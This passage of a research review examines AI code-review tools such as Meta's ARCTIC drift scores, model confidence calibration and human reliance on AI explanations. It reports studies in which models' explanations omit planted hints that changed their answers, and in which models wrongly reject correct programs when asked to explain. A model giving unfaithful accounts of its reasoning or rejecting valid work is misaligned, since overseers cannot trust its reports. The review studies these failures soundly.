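*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study by Lund University and JetBrains, which makes code editors, found a similar demand. Seventeen practitioners helped design a review tool that shows the risk of each file and line. Of 43 professionals surveyed afterwards, 63% expected the prototype to reduce their review effort, though this is an expectation and not a measured saving. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the demand partly to the fact that lines the model generated with low confidence look the same as any others.

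### Scoring the gap between request and code

Meta's ARCTIC, which its researchers described in July 2026, tries to recover the intent that reviewers find missing. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique*, it works in four steps:

1. A language model infers the developer's intent from the change's title, linked tasks and the developer's conversation with the coding agent. It doesn't see the code.
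2. A model summarises the code as a list of tasks, without seeing the conversation, the author's summary or the test plan.
3. A model compares the intent with the summary and gives a drift score from 0 for a close match to 100 for a complete mismatch.
4. A separate tool ranks the regions of code that most need a person's attention and writes a reason for each.

The second step leaves out the conversation because a model that had read the request might repeat the request as its description of the code.

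Suppose a developer asks an agent to make an online shop retry failed payments. The first three steps might produce this comparison:

| Inferred intent | Summary of the code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a failed payment twice | Retries failed payments twice | Met |
| Wait two seconds between attempts | Waits two seconds between attempts | Met |
| Log every failed attempt | Logs only the last failure | Partly met |
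| None | Retries failed refunds twice | Unrequested and risky |

In ARCTIC, the model combines these results by following written descriptions of five bands rather than a formula. This change fits the moderate band, 26 to 50, where the code meets most of the intent but falls short on some of it or adds something harmful. The model might give it 45, while a colleague who worried more about refunding customers twice might give it 55, which is in the next band. If the author fixed the logging and removed the refund retries, the score should fall to 10 or below.

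The itemised comparison is more useful than the score of 45 because an entry like "retries failed refunds" identifies the problem. The score also measures drift from the request rather than risk. If a developer asks an agent to delete a permission check and the agent does exactly that, the drift is zero.

Meta's researchers tested the scores on 118 changes that people had rated with the same descriptions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

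| Band | Score | Changes people put here | ARCTIC agreed | Share of ARCTIC's placements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 0–10 | 24 | 20 | 95% |
| Minor drift | 11–25 | 18 | 14 | 58% |
| Moderate drift | 26–50 | 20 | 7 | 33% |
| Significant drift | 51–75 | 25 | 9 | 47% |
| Major drift | 76–100 | 31 | 26 | 79% |

ARCTIC assigned the right band to 76 changes, or 64.4%. Its weighted kappa was 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This measure weights errors by the square of their distance, so missing by two bands counts four times as much as missing by one. Most of ARCTIC's errors were off by only one band, which is why its kappa is much higher than its exact-match rate.

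The researchers also chose changes from across the whole scale, which tends to raise a weighted kappa. ARCTIC placed 84% of the changes in the two extreme bands correctly, but only 48% of those in the middle three. An author can therefore take a score of 5 or 90 fairly seriously, while a score of 45 is mostly a reason to read the list.

### Reasons for inspecting particular code

ARCTIC's ranked regions resemble the highlights Meta drew from attention weights, but ARCTIC gives a written reason for each region. One pass of a language model proposes regions and a second rejects weak ones. The tool favours correctness, security and performance, partly because security accounted for only 2% of comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer, compared with 19% of the human comments that had led to improvements.

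The researchers compared the two tools on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem and 90 whose authors had fixed the problems. On the 208 changes, only 10.8% of the new tool's findings matched an issue that a person had raised, and the tool found 9.7% of those issues. At least one of its top five findings was in the right place for 9.8% of the changes. The existing tool scored about 3% on all three measures.

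Some unmatched findings may be real faults that the human reviewers missed, so the true precision could be higher. But a reviewer who trusted the ranking would still miss most of what colleagues noticed.

The paper's broader measure is how often each tool correctly decided whether a change needed a comment. The new tool did so for 58.2% of the problem changes, compared with 23.9% for the old one, which the paper calls a 2.4-fold improvement. If the published scores are simple shares, the figures for the whole set imply that the new tool also commented on about 38% of the fixed changes, compared with 5% for the old one. Each tool would then have commented on problem changes at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than on fixed ones, so much of the improvement may come from commenting more often rather than from better judgement.

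### What happened when authors saw the drift score

In spring 2026, Meta showed drift scores in a new version of its review page. The researchers studied consecutive versions of the same change, keeping pairs in which the earlier version scored above 25 and the intent stayed much the same. The author used the page that showed the score in 94 pairs and did not use it in 99. Drift fell by 5.76 points more when the author used that page. The overall average fall was 11.82 points, which implies a fall of about 14.8 points with the score and 9.0 without it.

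This is weak evidence that the score helped. The reported p-value of 0.026 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05. A second test, based on ranks instead of averages, gave 0.063. Authors also chose whether to use the new page, and those who did may have been more willing to revise their work. Finally, the researchers measured improvement with the same score the authors had seen, so, as in Meta's trial of risk warnings, a lower score may not mean better code.

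Some authors can now use ARCTIC to review their own changes. If the drift is low and the tool flags no regions, the author confirms that the change is correct and can then land it without a colleague reading it first. The flagging is an unreliable safeguard, since the tool flagged nothing in about 42% of the changes with known problems.

Meta has attributed zero defects to self-reviewed changes since the launch, but developers reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes. The paper calls the higher rate acceptable for an early system, but the process selects changes that look safe, so their revert rate should be lower than that of standard changes.

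The paper doesn't give the number of self-reviewed changes, and if that number is small, both results could be due to chance. For example, two reverts in 600 changes would be a rate of 0.33%, while the standard rate would result in one revert. At Meta's usual incident rate of two in a thousand, 600 changes would cause no incidents about 30% of the time.

Engineers gave the summaries of inferred intent 101 thumbs up and 11 thumbs down. These ratings suggest that the summaries matched what the engineers thought each change was for, but they don't show that reviewers who read the summaries found more faults.

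### What a written reason costs

ARCTIC's tests are unusual in reporting the cost of each method per change:

| Task | Method | Tokens | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the intent | One prompt | 8,089 | 22.6 | F1 of 0.844 |
| Infer the intent | Agent working in several steps | 52,191 | 52.3 | F1 of 0.860 |
| Find code to inspect | Existing AI reviewer | 417,849 | 335.9 | Right place in top five for 3.0% of problem changes |
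| Find code to inspect | Ranked regions | 84,757 | 55.4 | Right place in top five for 9.8% |

The agent used more than six times as many tokens to infer intent and improved F1 by 0.016. The better method for finding code to inspect used a fifth of the tokens and a sixth of the time. So a company can't assume that longer analysis will produce better reasons.

At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the ranked regions would cost about 42 cents per change and the existing reviewer about $2.09. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour takes a minute to read a set of reasons, the reading costs about $1.67, or four times the 42 cents spent producing them. A company should therefore usually worry more about whether the reasons are useful than about how much they cost to produce.

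### Why a fluent reason may not explain the score

A written reason can be sensible but unrelated to the score beside it. If Meta asked a language model to explain a Diff Risk Score, the model would have no access to the calculation. It could only read the change and suggest what might be risky.

A model's explanation of its own answer can also leave out things that affected the answer, because the model writes the explanation to fit the text so far and nothing in this process makes it list every influence. For example, the title "Routine cleanup" might lower a model's risk rating, while the written reason mentions only that the change has good tests.

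Researchers can test whether a model explains its reasoning faithfully by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 language models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion of which answer the user favoured. If a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. In those cases, individual models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did.

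These models write out their reasoning before they answer. A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hints in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answers in only 28.6%. This matters for code review because a review page will usually show a short final explanation instead of pages of reasoning. If the tool stored the reasoning, an investigator could at least read it after an incident.

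Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are very different from code review, and Young notes that different ways of judging the same responses changed the measured rate by up to 12.9 percentage points. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful.

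Asking a model for a reason can also change its verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models judge whether short programs met their specifications, with and without asking for an explanation. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 58.5% when it also had to explain. Requiring an explanation reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from four to zero, but it also rejected 53 more correct ones.

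The effect varied by model. On the same tasks, wrongful rejections rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 but fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small. Most of these models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the risk of turning on explanations without retesting the verdicts. Of the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct programs, 48% were claims of a general logic error, often without an example of a failing input, and 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the specification.

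### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Even a reason that faithfully reports what produced the verdict can be wrong about the code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a program that releases a block of memory and then uses it again, a common security fault. A language model correctly called the program vulnerable but put the fault in the wrong place, because it relied on an outdated comment that made an earlier function appear to release the memory. A developer who trusted the explanation could change a line that worked and leave the real fault in the code.

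Hu and colleagues had two security experts audit explanations from four recent models for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of responses relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided, such as what an unseen function does. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge.

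The researchers then had six models fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. The record lists the relevant variables, each operation on memory, the order of events and the verdict. A program checks most of it against the code. Flaws were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with incorrect ones. For example, 39% of the records in each group contained a wrong or misplaced change in the state of memory. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model whose verdicts are usually correct also gives sound reasons.

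Some of these flaws may be mistakes in filling in a long form, because the checks treat certain omissions as errors even if the verdict didn't depend on them. Other studies have found much better explanations. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), one reviewer rated 205 of 210 explanations from GPT-5.4 fully correct, and another rated 209 fully correct. For a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B, the counts were 122 and 138. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports that 93.6% of its ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations were top marks. It also found that models that were worse at detecting faults explained them worse.

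The studies used different tasks and standards, so their numbers don't directly conflict. Together they suggest that a strong model can accurately describe the code it is given, but that its explanations become less reliable when they depend on code or facts it wasn't given. High accuracy ratings also don't show whether the explanations are faithful.

### How much a stated confidence is worth

Some tools add the model's own rating of its confidence, such as the 8 out of 10 that Meta's RADAR requires. A reviewer might take that as an 80% chance that the model is right.

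*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 programming tasks from real projects. For each of three models, one agent wrote a patch, and another running on the same model read the patch and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
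| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The low values in the AUC column are the more serious problem. A company that knows how often patches work can scale the estimates down, which reduced GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so they would still barely separate working patches from broken ones.

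Agents that saw only the task, before anyone had written a patch, separated successes from failures slightly better in all three cases. The differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking patch may raise the model's confidence.

A model's confidence may be even less reliable in large codebases. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) counted how often three models wrote insecure code but rated it at least 80% likely to be secure. This happened in 9% to 17% of cases on small, self-contained tasks and in 70% to 83% on tasks in real repositories. The study also counted a patch as insecure if it failed the project's tests, which raises the figures, and the models were fairly small or old.

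*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on general questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A team that uses a confidence threshold should therefore measure how often its own model is right at that threshold, and measure again whenever the model changes.

### Reasons that point to checkable code

Someone who only wants to find faults can argue that faithfulness doesn't matter much, because a reason that leads the reviewer to a real bug is useful whatever produced the score.

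One of Kaddour and colleagues' cases supports this. A patch to a library catalogue added a missing field to the list of data the program requests. An agent asked to judge the patch gave it an 85% chance of working because it resembled existing code. A second agent, told to look for bugs, gave it 25% and pointed out that the function "get_doc" would still leave the field out of the response. The patch failed. A reviewer could have opened that function and confirmed the problem without knowing how the model arrived at 25%.

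Asking for bugs in this way cost 52 cents per patch instead of 23. It reduced overconfidence in all three models, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so they became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing the two. A specific bug report may still be useful even if the percentage beside it is not.

The reply works best when the reason names a place and a consequence. A reason like "This matches existing patterns" gives the reviewer little to test, and laboratory experiments have examined how such explanations can persuade people to accept wrong advice. Even a specific reason takes time to check. If each of ARCTIC's findings takes three minutes to check and 10.8% match a problem that a colleague would have raised, a reviewer spends about 28 minutes per match, even when every change is already known to contain a problem.

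Software can do some of the checking first. Jin and Chen propose asking the model to fix the fault it claims to have found, then running the same tests on the original and fixed programs. If both pass, the claimed fault may not exist, although the tests could also be too weak to reveal it.

Hu and colleagues' checker caught every misordered memory operation that they planted in the structured records, with few false alarms. It was much worse at spotting unsupported assumptions, which require a language model to judge the text. With two of the three models they tried, it caught between 20% and 55% of them. "No other code calls this function" may be such an assumption. The claim is specific, but a checker that reads only the change can't confirm it, so someone still has to search the rest of the codebase.

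## How people use scores and explanations in experiments

Researchers can seldom study how people respond to wrong scores in real work, because organisations rarely know which scores were wrong. One exception is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which used a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study whether staff followed wrong scores.

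### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The hotline's staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they also saw a score from 1 to 20. The system predicted how likely each child was to be removed from home by the authorities and how likely each was to be reported again, and it showed the highest of these scores across all the children. If any child's removal score reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

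The fault made some database queries return zero, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from corrected data, so for each call they could compare the score staff had seen, the score staff should have seen, and what staff did. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

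| Calls after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15, all others | about 30% |

Staff were much better at resisting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated about twice as often as they did for other calls in that range. Later findings supported these choices. The social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others. When a "mandatory" label was a mistake, the investigation rate was only nine percentage points lower. Some of those calls may have deserved an investigation anyway, since most errors were small and a family with a correct score of 17 is not much safer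 than one with 18.

Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. They had no explanation of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the score's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records.

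When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, staff investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. This result may overstate how well staff compensated for wrong scores. They investigated 58% of such calls before the launch and 71% afterwards, and a low score can't have prompted the increase. The recalculated scores may partly explain it. They drew on records that can change as a case develops, such as who the suspected abuser is, so an investigation could have raised a family's recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter less than the fault.

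The study also can't show that anyone noticed a wrong score, because staff who judged each call on its merits would have produced much the same pattern. Judging calls this way is still useful protection against wrong scores, but only as long as people keep doing it.

A later trial, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), measured harm directly. It randomly gave teams of social workers in another county access to a similar score for some reported families but not others, with a sample of 4,681. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose families the teams assessed with the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall and didn't simply investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score summarised family history and left more attention for what had changed. The teams knew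 what kind of records went into the score, but its benefit seems to have come mostly from how they used the time and attention it freed.

### Two reviewers with the same acceptance rate

Few settings have an outcome as clear as a hospital admission, so most experiments compare people's decisions with answers the researchers already know. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether people accept the right recommendations. If two code reviewers each receive 100 recommendations to approve or reject a change, 80 of them right, both could accept 80, but one could accept all the right ones while the other accepts 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones.

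| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong ones accepted) | 20% | 80% |
| Underreliance (share of right ones rejected) | 5% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 92 | 68 |

A and B would look the same in a usage log, but A catches 16 of the 20 errors and B catches four. B accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, as someone choosing at random would on average. B makes 68 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 that would have come from accepting everything.

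Now suppose an explanation persuades B to accept all 100 recommendations. B's accuracy rises from 68% to 80%, and a company that measured only accuracy would call the explanation a success. But B now accepts every wrong recommendation, so overreliance has risen from 80% to 100%. Researchers therefore have to report separately what people did with right and wrong advice.

### Readable models and missed mistakes

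*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions, and the model used either two inputs or eight. All the versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

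In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. They also said they were more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-input model without weights, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

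The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra ones added $700,000. People who saw the weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the inflated price less than people who didn't see them. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

Two changes removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then did no worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights had overloaded people with numbers, so they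 overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

The participants were not property experts, and they received a flat fee regardless of how well they did. Professional reviewers have more reason to be careful. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a readable regression like Meta's will make its errors obvious. A short note that a change is unlike those the model usually scores may help more than a full list of weights.

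### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a flaw in many earlier experiments that had found explanations helpful. The AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that persuaded people to agree with it would improve their results, as happened with Reviewer B.

They removed this advantage by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words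 or a short written argument.

Seeing the AI's answer and confidence helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%, but people who saw its answer and confidence got 89%. Those who also saw highlighted reasons for the answer got 88%, which was not a significant difference. Adding explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

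For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall figures did not show. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI's doubtful answers less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly.

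The explanations that participants liked best did not significantly improve their decisions on either the beer task or the logic questions. A person had written these explanations, which included a counter-argument when the AI was unsure. On the beer task, 70% of participants who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%.

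Showing only the model's confidence would be simpler than providing explanations, but it may not work for code. Bansal and colleagues corrected their review model's confidence so that it matched how often the model was right. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave confidence estimates that barely distinguished working patches from broken ones, and this kind of correction can't make the estimates better at telling them apart.

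### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations in these experiments may have failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the harm of a mistake. For example, if one answer in five is wrong and a mistake wastes ten minutes, accepting an answer unchecked wastes two minutes on average, so a check is worth making only if it takes less than two minutes.

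In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. In large, 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced overreliance because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. When the researchers wrote out the same route as "left, up, right" and so on, people accepted wrong answers as often as with no explanation. The written route took far more work to check than the drawn one.

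In another version, which only 15 people saw, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This is the best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the mazes were unusually favourable. Every wrong answer came with a visible error, and a single crossed wall was enough to prove the answer wrong. A written reason for a code change, however, can sound equally good whether or not the code works. Meta's highlighted hunks look like the drawn routes, but they show a reviewer where to start looking and contain nothing that could prove the score wrong.

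### Programmers judging AI-written code

Recent experiments with programmers are closer to code review. For *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues asked 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Someone who trusts the assertions can use them to test a program without reading all of it.

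The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and the second figure is about what tossing a coin would give. In the earlier table's terms, their underreliance was 26% and their overreliance 51%. They were equally confident whether they were right or wrong, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without duplicates. An incorrect assertion for this function failed to remove duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took about 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted one.

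Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Accurate comments made people spend about 20 seconds longer than no comment did but didn't make them significantly more accurate. When the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without a comment, while average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. The researchers tested the drop in accuracy only against accurate comments, where it was significant, so the comparison with no comment is weaker evidence. Even so, the incomplete comments seem to have made programmers feel they understood the code without helping them judge it.

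The assertions came from older models, and the programmers read short functions in an online survey, without the usual code review tools. Still, the difficulty of spotting a wrong assertion probably depends more on people than on which model wrote it. Kaufman and colleagues also found no sign that experienced programmers did better.

Explanations can also change where reviewers look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems. The developers started some reviews with comments by ChatGPT, some with comments that identified every planted problem, and the rest without any comments.

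Developers who started with comments concentrated on the lines the comments mentioned, while those who started without them looked in more varied places. This supports the worry that highlighting part of a change will draw attention away from the rest. Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's findings, and its comments helped them report more minor problems but no more serious ones. Even the complete set of comments saved no time, because developers had to understand and check each one. This suggests that better highlights would not necessarily make reviews shorter.

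Meta saw a similar drawback in live reviews. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials of a tool that writes a patch in response to a reviewer's comment. When reviewers could see the patches, reviews took longer because engineers felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. Collapsing the patches on the reviewer's screen, while leaving them available, removed the delay. An explanation that opens on request could avoid the same delay, although reviewers who never open it won't benefit.

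Preferences are a poor guide here as well. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, gave 111 master's students and 14 professionals pairs of patches for four real security flaws. Besides correctness, participants favoured patches that made it clear how they fixed the flaw, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. The researchers then told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although language models had written both. The label alone led some participants to switch to the supposedly human patch. Both patches in each pair had already passed the relevant tests, and the experiment didn't measure whether people could tell a good patch from a bad one.

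### Explanations with sources

People can sometimes do better with a language model's written answers when those answers include something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations strongly affected how much people relied on a model's answers. Adding sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. People also took inconsistencies within an explanation as a clue that the answer might be unreliable.

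The benefit presumably disappears if the sources are irrelevant or the links are broken. In code review, a source might be a link to the function that would fail, a test that reproduces the fault, or an earlier incident with the same cause. Reviewers can check each of these more quickly than a paragraph of argument, just as the drawn route was quicker to check than the written one.

These newer experiments are consistent with the older ones. Programmers accepted plausible errors, felt more confident after reading vague explanations and looked where a tool pointed, much as people had on simpler tasks. The experiments with sources and the maze studies both found that explanations help when they make a wrong answer easier to detect.

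### Results across hundreds of experiments

The results of individual experiments can depend heavily on the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. A g of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

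People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Adding an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change either result. The results depended more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, working with AI improved on both alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54).

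Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

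Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

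Studies that included explanations found larger gains over people alone, so explanations now appear more useful than they did in the 2024 result. But this doesn't show that explanations helped people catch errors. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to agree more often will also produce a larger gain. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Their audits of the AI agents' work covered only 30 papers at each stage.

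Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures. A company does something like this when it uses a score to choose which changes people read and leaves the reading to them. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, so the evidence is recent and doesn't yet establish that dividing the work causes the improvement.

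### How far the results carry to code review

Expert reviewers probably resist wrong advice better than the online participants in most of these experiments, because they know the code and are accountable for what they approve. The Allegheny staff had similar advantages, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. But the programmers who missed half of the bad assertions were not novices, so programming expertise may not be enough without knowledge of the particular system.

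Reviewers can also run tests, which affects how hard a change is to check more than the wording of an explanation could. Like the line that turns blue at the wall, a failing test shows that something is wrong without requiring anyone to follow an argument. But most changes have passed their tests before a reviewer sees them, and tests may not make it easier to check for faults that appear only under heavy traffic or with unusual data. Reviewers most need help with these faults, and persuasive but wrong explanations of them can do the most damage.

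The experiments differ most from real reviews in how common errors are. The advice was wrong in 16% of beer reviews and 20% of mazes, and half of the assertions in the programmers' survey were incorrect. At Meta's incident rate, only about one flagged change in 125 is harmful. People who expect an error every few minutes are likely to look harder than a reviewer at Meta, so the experiments may overstate how vigilant reviewers are.

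Because harmful changes are rare, appropriate reliance is also hard to measure at work. To see how reviewers handle 20 harmful flagged changes, a company would have to follow about 2,500 flagged changes, which would take almost five years for one reviewer who sees ten a week. Even then, if the reviewer caught 10 of the 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Meta's randomised trial of risk warnings relied on comments and final risk scores partly for this reason. A practical alternative is to give reviewers a mix of past changes known to be harmful or harmless, and compare groups that see the score alone, the score with reasons, or neither. Reviewers would know it was an exercise, but the company could count the errors each group caught.

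The Allegheny result applies least well to systems that skip review when scores are low. Staff there could correct scores that were too low because they took every call themselves. If the county had closed low-scoring calls automatically, the same staff would never have heard the calls that were wrongly scored low.
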